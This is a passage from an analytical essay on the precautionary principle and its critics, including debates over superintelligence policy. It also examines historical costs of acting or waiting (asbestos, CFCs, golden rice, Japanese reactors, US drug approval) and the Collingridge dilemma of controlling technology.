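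A defender can repair this version by letting ordinary benefits break ties. Peterson's other theorem covers a version that does not require indifference. The theorem assumes that when people lose an ordinary benefit, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the loss. Two options could then be equally good even though one is less likely to be fatal, which the precautionary rule does not allow.

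Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, replied that Peterson had treated uncertainty too narrowly and misstated the principle, and that some values cannot be compared so exactly. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then showed that the conflict remains even when people cannot compare every probability or every value. But Stewart admits in a note that a defender of precaution might reject the indifference between equally risky options, on which the simpler theorem depends.

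These theorems are a serious problem for anyone who gives catastrophe absolute priority. Such a person would have to give up every cure for cancer to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs for this reason, although *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that doing so creates other difficulties. One way to allow trade-offs is to give bad outcomes extra but limited weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this approach and argues that the extra weight should come from aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. If that is right, a person could reasonably hold back from a gamble even when they know its exact odds.

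### The argument from ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, wrote *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) with Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. They apply the principle only when harm could spread through a whole system and cause ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. They do not apply it to nuclear power on a modest scale, because an accident would be terrible but local.

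Their argument depends on repetition. If each use of a technology carries a probability p of ruin, and the uses are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each use of a technology carries a one in 1,000 chance of ruin, a single use seems fairly safe. After 1,000 uses the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and it approaches certainty with further use. A cost-benefit analysis of each use separately would not capture this cumulative risk, because the benefits of later uses depend on surviving the earlier ones. Taleb and his co-authors add that in systems with many connected parts, extreme events are more common than past experience suggests, so a long period without disaster is weak evidence of safety.

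The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on p staying about the same. If people learned enough from each use to halve the risk of the next, the total risk over any number of uses would stay below 0.2 percent. Holding back can also expose people to a repeated risk. If humanity runs a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year without a technology, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the technology carries a single 5 percent risk of extinction but afterwards cuts the yearly risk to 0.01 percent, the chance rises to about 86 percent. The argument from ruin therefore supports whichever course has the lower total risk, which is sometimes going ahead.

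Taleb and his co-authors applied their principle to genetically modified crops. They argued that modified genes can spread and nobody can recall them, that farmers plant the same varieties across the world, and that genetic engineers change more at once than traditional breeders, whose mistakes stay small and local. They wanted strict limits on the crops even though nobody had demonstrated serious harm.

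Critics answered that most of this is also true of conventional crops. Breeders have used radiation to cause random mutations, farmers planted uniform varieties long before genetic engineering, and the potatoes that failed in Ireland in the 1840s were not genetically modified. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, although weeds that had evolved resistance to herbicides were a major problem for farmers.

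Taleb and his co-authors are right that two decades of safe harvests do not prove modified crops safe, because that record cannot rule out a disaster that might happen once in 10,000 years. But the fact that genes spread is not enough to show a risk of global ruin, since a gene can spread widely and have little effect. They did not give a convincing account of how a modified maize plant could cause such ruin. Their argument is stronger for an engineered virus, because the virus would cause harm as it spread.

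### Rules that favour going ahead

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of modern transhumanism (the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology), proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004. He regards the freedom to innovate as critical to humanity. He wants anyone who proposes a restriction to count the opportunities it would destroy as well as the risks it would reduce, to rely on science instead of public fears, and to deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones. He also places the burden of proof on them.

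Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a similar default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems if and when they appear. He makes an exception for harms that are likely, immediate and catastrophic or irreversible. He and Taleb would both stop a technology that was clearly about to ruin everyone, so they disagree partly about evidence.

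These rules correct a real fault in maximin, which ignores every benefit above the worst case. Thierer's advice works well for a new phone application, because users will notice its faults and its maker can fix them, but it works badly for harms that appear late or that nobody can undo. Thierer and More also face the same difficulty as the Wingspread group, although they place the burden of proof on critics rather than developers. Under deep uncertainty, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses, and the choice of default determines the outcome before anyone has examined the technology.

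Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, goes further than More. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that people lack the power to destroy all of humanity and are capable of recovering from their mistakes. He recommends the approach of the forecaster Herman Kahn, who asked how survivors would rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter or half of the world's population. Planning for recovery produces useful inventions even if the disaster never comes. Survivors might even rebuild faster, just as countries that industrialized late could learn from earlier ones.

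Fuller's advice to build systems that people can easily repair is sensible, because it helps with disasters that nobody has predicted. But Fuller asserts without argument that recovery will always be possible, which is the point in dispute. The essay's main example, an Internet built to survive a nuclear attack, repeats an account that Herzfeld denied. A plan for survivors also does nothing to compensate the quarter or half of humanity who would die.

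Some resistance to new technology may come from attachment to the way things are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, whichever it was. Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias that applies to any quantity people could raise or lower. Someone who thinks raising it would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If so, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they cannot, they probably have a bias toward the status quo.

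Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test with human enhancement in mind, using intelligence as their main example. Applied to the pace of invention, the test is a problem for people who oppose both faster and slower progress, but not for those who want progress to slow down. It can also count against developers, because when work on a technology is already under way, continuing it is the status quo. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burdens or risks of a transition can be good reasons to stay put. People know they can survive under present conditions but have no such evidence about conditions that have never existed.

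### Precaution and advanced AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

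This is a precautionary rule much like the Wingspread one. The harms range from lost jobs and freedoms to extinction. Nobody has to prove they will happen, and those who want to build the technology have to persuade scientists and the public that it is safe. The prohibition would not cover other AI, which makes it far easier to defend as proportionate than a halt to the whole field. The demand for public support also answers part of Häggström's objection about consent.

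The demand for scientific consensus is harder to assess, because it may never be met if researchers can learn how to control a superintelligence only by studying one. The signatories could answer that theory and work on weaker systems may be enough, or that nobody should build a superintelligence if they are not. Bostrom worries that a pause could drive the work into secret military programmes. This is relevant to Steel's test of consistency, because a prohibition with that effect might increase the chance of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Its defenders therefore need to show that governments could enforce it.

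In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues for a milder form of precaution that puts the burden on developers to show that the risks are manageable but does not ban development. He points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 and can already destroy itself. He argues that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is therefore unproven, and that even an AI with the right goals might share the danger.

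The biological evidence is thin. It compares one young species with the most successful survivors of all the others, a bias Klotz acknowledges, and machines may differ from animals in relevant ways. His reading of precaution does not depend on this evidence, however. He bases that reading on wording close to Rio's, which he calls the principle's strongest form. But the Rio text does not mention a burden of proof, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies it as weaker than the Wingspread text, which does mention one.

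Moving the burden of proof to developers also achieves little until somebody says what would count as proof. A drug company knows it must run trials, which begin with a few volunteers and small doses. Klotz does not say what a developer of general AI would have to demonstrate. Requiring certainty would amount to a ban, while accepting the developer's own assurance would change nothing.

### Unpredictability on its own

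The argument from unknown harm starts with harm that nobody can now foresee, which does not meet the conditions in any of the official texts. The Rio and Wingspread wordings both require a threat. The European Commission explicitly requires that somebody has identified a possible negative effect and that scientists have evaluated it as far as they can. Maximin cannot be applied to unforeseen harm either, because nobody can compare worst outcomes without a list of outcomes.

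Unpredictability alone can trigger at least one precautionary rule, which Peterson stated in 2003. It excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. Nobody can show that developing a transformative technology has no chance of ending in disaster, so the rule excludes development. Nobody can show this about holding back either, so the rule excludes that too and leaves no option. Taleb and his co-authors come closest to a usable rule of this kind, because they do not require anyone to know the exact mechanism of harm. But they still require that the harm could spread everywhere and be irreversible, and people can often learn in advance how a technology spreads.

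Ignorance can still justify smaller measures. The economist Alan Randall argues that the more a precaution is likely to teach people about a threat, the less serious the threat and the weaker the evidence can be to justify it. The European Commission likewise counts funding research and warning the public as precautionary measures. A developer who knows of no route to catastrophe could therefore have a duty to look for one and to test the technology in stages, but not to abandon it. Once someone describes a credible route, much stronger measures can be reasonable even if its probability is unknown. Joy's warning about self-replicating machines would have justified strict containment of any experiment with them long before anyone knew whether they would work.

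## What going ahead and holding back have cost in past cases

Defenders of precaution often point to products that stayed on sale long after someone warned about them, while critics point to useful products that regulators delayed. Researchers have estimated how much harm the mistake did in a few of these cases.

The best-known collection of neglected warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, a European Union body. In a closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors say they asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did about it. The agency acknowledges that most of its authors took part in the events they describe and hold strong views. Some economists who have estimated the cost of delay hold equally strong views.

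### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than a hundred products from it. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, traces the first warning to 1898, when a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a patient of 33 who said that the nine other people in his workroom had all died at about thirty, but nobody checked his story. In 1906 a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

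In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 percent of employees who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two. For some patients, the only exposure was playing on asbestos waste dumps as children. Britain banned all asbestos in 1999.

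One reason for the delay was that asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, and factories were gradually reducing the dust in the meantime. Evidence of harm therefore always concerned older, dustier conditions. Manufacturers could say that current conditions were safe, and nobody could test this for another twenty years. Gee and Greenberg also describe a "pensioners' party fallacy", in which workers took the healthy retired colleagues at the company's annual party as evidence of safety, overlooking those whom asbestos had killed.

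Gee and Greenberg expected asbestos to cause between 250,000 and 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following decades. They multiplied the higher figure by €1 million per life, a value common in transport studies, to get a cost of €400 billion. This overstates the cost of ignoring the warnings, because many of the victims would have inhaled the dust before any plausible ban. A Dutch study comes closer to measuring the cost of delay. It estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims and saved 41 billion guilders. However, the study was done for Greenpeace Netherlands, a campaign group.

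The main objection to the €400 billion figure is that it leaves out the benefits of asbestos. Asbestos insulated boilers and lined brakes, and a writer in 1919 claimed that it could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. But American oil refineries were already using mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s, and most uses of asbestos had substitutes by the 1970s. The benefits are therefore a serious objection to a ban in 1900, a weak one to a ban in 1965, and hardly any objection to enforcing the dust rules of 1931.

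### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace poisonous gases in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans. For the first four decades, no one warned that CFCs could cause harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A year later, as *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* recounts, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that they were also powerful greenhouse gases.

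Governments responded faster to CFCs than they had to asbestos. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary agreement to limit production in 1979. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control the chemicals, in 1987. The Open University notes that they acted before anyone had evidence linking the Antarctic hole to CFCs, or definite examples of damage to people or ecosystems.

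According to estimates from the European agency's second volume, summarized by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), action from 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. It also avoids greenhouse gases equivalent to 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades, worth €2,150 billion at an assumed price of €10 a tonne. At €50 a tonne, the climate benefit would be worth five times as much.

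These figures measure what people gained by acting in 1987. To estimate what they lost by waiting after 1974, somebody would have to model an earlier treaty and subtract the cost of replacing CFCs sooner. The estimates of avoided disease also compare the treaty with a world that never responds, even as the damage becomes obvious, so they probably overstate the gain. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman, who led the British team in Antarctica, credited the approaching end of the problem to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

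### Golden rice

Golden rice, which Joy thought was probably a good thing, contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002. But the rice was genetically modified, so it needed special approval, and environmental groups opposed it. Greenpeace argued that children would have to eat impossible amounts of it, that cheaper remedies existed, and that the industry wanted to use it to win acceptance for other modified crops. More than a decade later, no country had approved it for farmers.

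*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India lost about 1.4 million healthy life-years because golden rice was delayed by ten years. The estimate starts from an earlier finding that India loses 2.3 million such years annually to death, blindness and illness from vitamin A deficiency. In the more pessimistic of two scenarios, golden rice would save about 204,000 of these years annually, or 9 percent. Over ten years, that comes to 2.04 million, or 1.42 million if later years are discounted at 3 percent. Farmers would have taken years to adopt the seed whenever it was released, so part of this loss would come after the decade to which the paper assigns it.

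The anthropologist Glenn Stone disputes the starting date. In *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, he reported that breeders in the Philippines had spent over 14 years crossing the trait into local varieties, and that their best results still yielded less than the same plants without it. On this view, the rice was not ready, regardless of what Greenpeace did. In *Disembedding grain*, Stone and Glover call the difficulty of breeding the trait into suitable varieties the main obstacle.

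Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Approval covered a single insertion of the new genes, so breeders had to cross that one version into every local variety instead of trying many versions in parallel. This argument is plausible, but it does not show that parallel breeding would have succeeded by 2002. If it had succeeded in 2007, the undiscounted loss up to 2012 would be half as large.

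A finished seed would also have had to reach the children who needed it. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), Stone said that the rice had no company to grow marketable quantities of seed and no clear route to poor families. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. The figure of 1.4 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the harm to India from ten years without a working crop, but not of how much of that harm the crop's opponents are to blame for.

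### Japan's reactors

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Japan gradually shut down its other reactors, about fifty of them, because nobody could be sure that they would survive a similar shock. Power companies burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population.

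They concluded that the closures had killed more people than the accident. But closing the other reactors could not undo that accident, so a better comparison is with the number of people future accidents would have killed. Hansson counts one accident with core damage per 1,500 reactor years. At that rate, fifty reactors running for four years would have had roughly 0.13 such accidents, so each accident would have had to kill nearly 10,000 people for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they caused in those cities alone. Fukushima killed far fewer, even including deaths from the evacuation. Japanese reactors may face a higher risk than the world average because of earthquakes, and an accident also destroys homes and livelihoods. Even so, the closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

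The estimate of 1,280 deaths is less certain than it looks, because it is hard to isolate the effect of prices. The government also urged people to save electricity, and the disaster changed daily life in other ways. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

### American drug approval after 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 the United States responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new kinds of drug fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after. He used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. He then used sales to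 estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and subtracted what the law had saved them by keeping out ineffective ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman's critics doubt that the law caused the whole decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed such a strict law. In the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain, so something else, perhaps a shortage of promising ideas, lowered the number in both countries.

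The number of new drugs is also a weak measure of their quality. When American regulators reviewed drugs approved before 1962, they judged nearly a third ineffective. Peltzman tried to allow for ineffective drugs by using sales, but sales are a poor guide to value when doctors and patients cannot tell which drugs work. The law probably slowed innovation, though by less than he thought. It was not needed to stop thalidomide, because a regulator had already kept the drug off the American market under the old rules.

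### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* contained no cases of needless precaution. Its editors had invited industry representatives to suggest some but received no suitable ones. The second volume (2013) included a study of false alarms intended to fill this gap.

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and found 88 claims that regulators had overreacted. They counted a case as a true false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. A warning label counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not. They relied on international scientific reviews where they could,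 then on national ones, and on individual studies where there were no reviews.

| Category | Cases | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence showed a hazard and exposure to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators had taken no action |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The activity posed a different risk |
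| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk created or increased another |
| True false positive | 4 | The case met both conditions |

Two of the four remaining cases have little to do with holding back. In 1976 the United States vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after reports that the vaccine might cause a rare nerve disease. In 1971 the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the crop again. In the other two cases, the government restricted a product. It required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and it was slow to approve the irradiation of food to kill germs.

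Hansen and Tickner's numbers do not support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Most of the 88 claims came from a handful of writers who thought that society worried too much, some of whom listed any scare they considered exaggerated. Few of the claims held up, which shows that such lists are unreliable, but not how often regulators are wrong, because nobody sampled their decisions. The agency's missed dangers are not a sample either, since its first volume examined a selection of known hazards.

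The share of false positives also depends on which cases are counted. Four of the 88 cases were false positives, or 5 percent. Without the unresolved cases and those in which regulators never acted, the share is four out of 45, or 9 percent. If every unresolved case eventually met both conditions, the share would rise to 41 percent. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

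The definition of a false positive matters even more than the count. A restriction qualifies only if the suspected risk did not exist, regardless of whether the restriction did more good than harm. Reactors can melt down, so closing them could never be a false positive, however many people died of cold as a result. The study classified nuclear power as a risk that critics had defined too narrowly, partly because they had overlooked its cost and its waste, and placed genetically modified organisms among the unresolved cases. Its screening therefore excludes the errors that Neidell and his colleagues, and Wesseler and Zilberman, were trying to measure.

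### Why there is no general error rate

To find out how often people wrongly hold back, a researcher would need to list every technology that people have stopped and know how each would have turned out. Asbestos deaths were recorded on death certificates, but a drug abandoned in the laboratory has no patients, and often nobody outside the company knows it existed. Peltzman had to infer his missing drugs from a trend. Wesseler and Zilberman could be more specific only because golden rice already existed as a prototype and others had measured the disease it was meant to prevent. Cases where people were right to hold back are just as hard to count, because the harm they prevented never happened.

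Each estimate also depends on a story about what would have happened otherwise:

| Case | Estimate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in the Netherlands | 34,000 more victims | A ban in 1965 instead of 1993 |
| CFCs worldwide | 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided | No action from 1987 |
| Golden rice in India | 1.4 million healthy life-years lost | Release in 2002 instead of 2012 |
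| Reactors in Japan | 1,280 deaths in 21 cities | Electricity prices that had not risen |
| Drug approval in the United States | A loss equal to a 5–10% tax on drugs | New drugs appearing as the earlier pattern predicted |

Any of these results could change if the decision were compared with a different alternative. Gee and Greenberg warn that some synthetic fibres also cause cancer, so an early asbestos ban would have saved fewer people if builders had switched to those. The estimates cannot simply be added together, because they measure different outcomes over different periods. Historians and economists chose these cases because the stakes were high or the decisions controversial, so the cases are a poor guide to the average decision.

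These cases are useful mainly for showing how people go wrong. Except in the early years of CFCs, the costs came from effects that somebody had already pointed out. Decision-makers gave those effects too little weight, both when they went ahead and when they held back. Inspectors had described the harm from asbestos, and nutritionists knew what vitamin A does for children.

None of these decisions involved a chance of human extinction. Humanity survived every mistake and could still measure the harm and change course, although Britain took a century to do so with asbestos. If a past technology had destroyed humanity, nobody would be alive to record it, so even a complete list of past errors would leave out the worst kind. Someone considering a technology that might cause extinction can learn from golden rice how much a delay may harm people alive now. They have to estimate the chance of extinction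 from an analysis of the technology itself, as physicists did before Trinity when they calculated whether the bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

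## The Collingridge dilemma: controlling a technology early or late

To prevent a technology from doing harm, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. In his 1980 statement of the dilemma of control, Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can rarely meet both conditions at once. At first they know too little about the technology's effects on society to justify controlling it, and by the time the effects are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

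Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but could not have foreseen the air pollution cars would cause. Later governments could measure the pollution, but by then too much depended on cars for anyone to change them quickly.

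The dilemma combines an information problem and a power problem, which need different remedies. Forecasting and testing can help with missing information. Power depends on money, law and politics, and people may lack the power to control a technology even when everyone agrees that it is harmful. CFCs were mainly an information problem, because the first warning came decades after their introduction but governments then acted fairly quickly. Asbestos became mainly a power problem once Britain had adopted dust rules, which it barely enforced.

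### How lead became entrenched in petrol

A technology becomes entrenched when other technologies, habits and investments have adapted to it so much that changing it is slow and costly. Collingridge's example was lead in petrol.

Early car engines "knocked" when the fuel ignited too soon. Engineers could prevent this by compressing the fuel less before burning it. Ford's Model T, launched in 1908, had a compression ratio of only 3.98 to 1, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. But engines run more efficiently at higher compression, so carmakers wanted a fuel that would not knock.

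Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, knew of at least two ways to stop engine knock. One was to add alcohol to petrol. In 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol, and praised how cleanly the fuel burned. He also discovered that tetraethyl lead, a compound described in an old German patent, stopped the knocking. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that alcohol made from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon and that lead was expected to be much more profitable. At this point the company could still have chosen either.

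In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive. A year later, with that investment already made, Midgley and his superior told the public that scientists knew of no alternative, although Midgley had demonstrated one himself.

By 1937 at least 70 percent of American petrol contained the additive, and only one major brand did not use it. Ethyl refused to supply dealers who cut prices or used alcohol in other fuels, until the courts stopped this practice. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, a government regulator, ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe.

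Engines also adapted to leaded fuel. *A Historical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Gasoline Octane Number* traces how closely compression ratios and the fuel's resistance to knocking have depended on each other since 1925. Better fuel let carmakers raise compression, and the new engines then needed that fuel. After that, a government that banned lead without a substitute would have left drivers with cars that ran badly.

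Entrenchment also made the information problem worse. For about forty years the manufacturers paid for all the research on the additive. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how they financed scientists who were willing to support them. The most influential, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view in 1965, and he and his colleagues showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

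Another technology, the catalytic converter, did much to end the use of lead in petrol. Converters clean exhaust fumes but stop working if the fuel contains lead, and in 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit them. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in lead in 1973, and the makers of lead additives fought the order all the way to the Supreme Court. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in petrol fell by half, and the amount in the average American's blood fell by 37 percent. After Needleman published a study in 1979 linking lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence, the industry's trade association still asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation, according to Mike Sutton in *Chemistry World*.

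Leaded petrol is a good example of the power problem but a poor one of the information problem, because scientists foresaw the harm early. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about lead dust on busy streets. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The government also had the power to act. New York State had already banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined the danger.

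The committee studied 252 people for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still be harmful and asked for further research, which the Public Health Service never did. Officials therefore had a specific reason for concern but no proof. Needleman was a party to the later dispute and is hardly neutral, but the committee's warning supports his account. Whether people know enough to control a new technology depends on how much they can foresee, what standard of evidence applies, and who has to meet it.

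### Increasing returns

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how one technology can take over a market and become hard to displace. In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Each technology has increasing returns, meaning it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For example, more users may lead to better designs or more repair shops.

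Suppose that half the people prefer A by 5 units and the other half prefer B by 5 units, and that each earlier adopter makes a technology worth 1 unit more. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

n_A − n_B > 5

where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each. Once A is six adopters ahead, everybody chooses it and its lead only grows. The same is true of B. On average one of them wins after 36 people have chosen, and at the start each has an equal chance.

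A regulator who persuaded the first three people to choose A would raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Changing the outcome later would be much harder. Once A was 100 adopters ahead, the regulator would have to pay 95 units to make B as attractive as A, even to someone who naturally prefers B. But at the start, when the regulator could easily influence the outcome, it would not yet know which technology would turn out better.

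A technology that starts out better but improves slowly can also win against one that would eventually have overtaken it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this happens often, because anyone who can see that a rival is better can profit by promoting it. Their argument is weaker for leaded fuel, since most of the harm fell on people who did not choose the fuel. The model also assumes that returns keep growing. If they level off, both technologies may survive.

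### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge thought people had put too much effort into predicting the effects of new technologies, and that these predictions would keep failing. He advised choosing technologies that people could still change after discovering a mistake. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that many scholars cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. Read on its own, the dilemma seems hopeless, because it is always too early or too late to act.

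An invented example shows what this involves. A region expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. It could build one nuclear reactor, which takes ten years and costs $8 billion, or ten wind farms that each supply 100 megawatts on average, take two years and cost $1 billion. The total cost depends on how much demand actually grows:

| | Demand grows by 1,000 megawatts | Demand grows by 400 megawatts |
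|---|---|---|
| One reactor | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Wind farms, built as needed | $10 billion | $4 billion |

Collingridge's central idea was that decisions should be corrigible, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, then correct it without much cost or delay. For example, a region that builds wind farms to meet rising electricity demand can stop after four if demand grows slowly. If it starts a nuclear reactor instead, it has to finish the reactor or write off what it has spent, because a half-built reactor produces no electricity.

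He also advised people to keep their options open by not relying on a single technology. If the region builds wind farms, it can switch to solar panels or better turbines for later units. But ten farms with the same turbines would share any design fault and all produce less in calm weather, so his advice favours a mixture of sources.

A system tolerates error if the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. The wind farms tolerate error better than the reactor, because they cost at most $2 billion more than the reactor, while the reactor can cost $4 billion more than they do. They also tolerate breakdowns better, since a fault at one farm removes a tenth of the supply and a fault in the reactor removes all of it.

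Finally, Collingridge warned against large units that take a long time to build, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Large units may be cheaper to run, but they make mistakes expensive. The reactor has all of these features, and the infrastructure it depends on includes fuel enrichment and waste storage. Wind farms have some of them, because nearly all their cost comes at the start and they may need new power lines.

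Collingridge added that planners can hide their own mistakes in what he called a "hedging circle". Fearing a shortage of electricity, they forecast high demand and build a large power station. Customers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the forecast appears to have been right.

Japan's costly switch to imported fuel after Fukushima supports Collingridge's concern about depending on one technology, but nuclear power's safety record counts against it. Edward Parson, an American law professor, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that societies have managed the risk of reactor accidents well even though engineers cannot fully calculate it. Reactors are few, competent organisations run them, and nearly everyone accepts strict safety rules, so precautions are built into the equipment and the daily routine. He thinks nuclear waste and the theft of material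 for weapons are less well controlled.

Small units can be much harder to supervise than large ones. Parson mentions gene-editing kits that cost about $200 and might let thousands of hobbyists design microbes at home. Each kit is cheap and quick to replace, as Collingridge would want, but nobody could recall a dangerous microbe after it had spread. Collingridge's advice to keep units small works best when the main risk is wasted investment.

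### How much foresight this still requires

Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and people cannot decide how much to buy without some forecast. In the energy example, the reactor is cheaper on average if the chance of high demand is above two-thirds. Engineers can estimate early how long a reactor will take to build, which partly supports Collingridge's view that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. But they cannot tell from this estimate whether the flexibility is worth its price. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected.

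Croy therefore recommends developing some corrigible options, without requiring every technology to be corrigible. If a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a faster and less flexible approach may be better. Genus and Stirling see a similar difficulty with climate change, which seems to need large, quick changes rather than the small steps Collingridge preferred.

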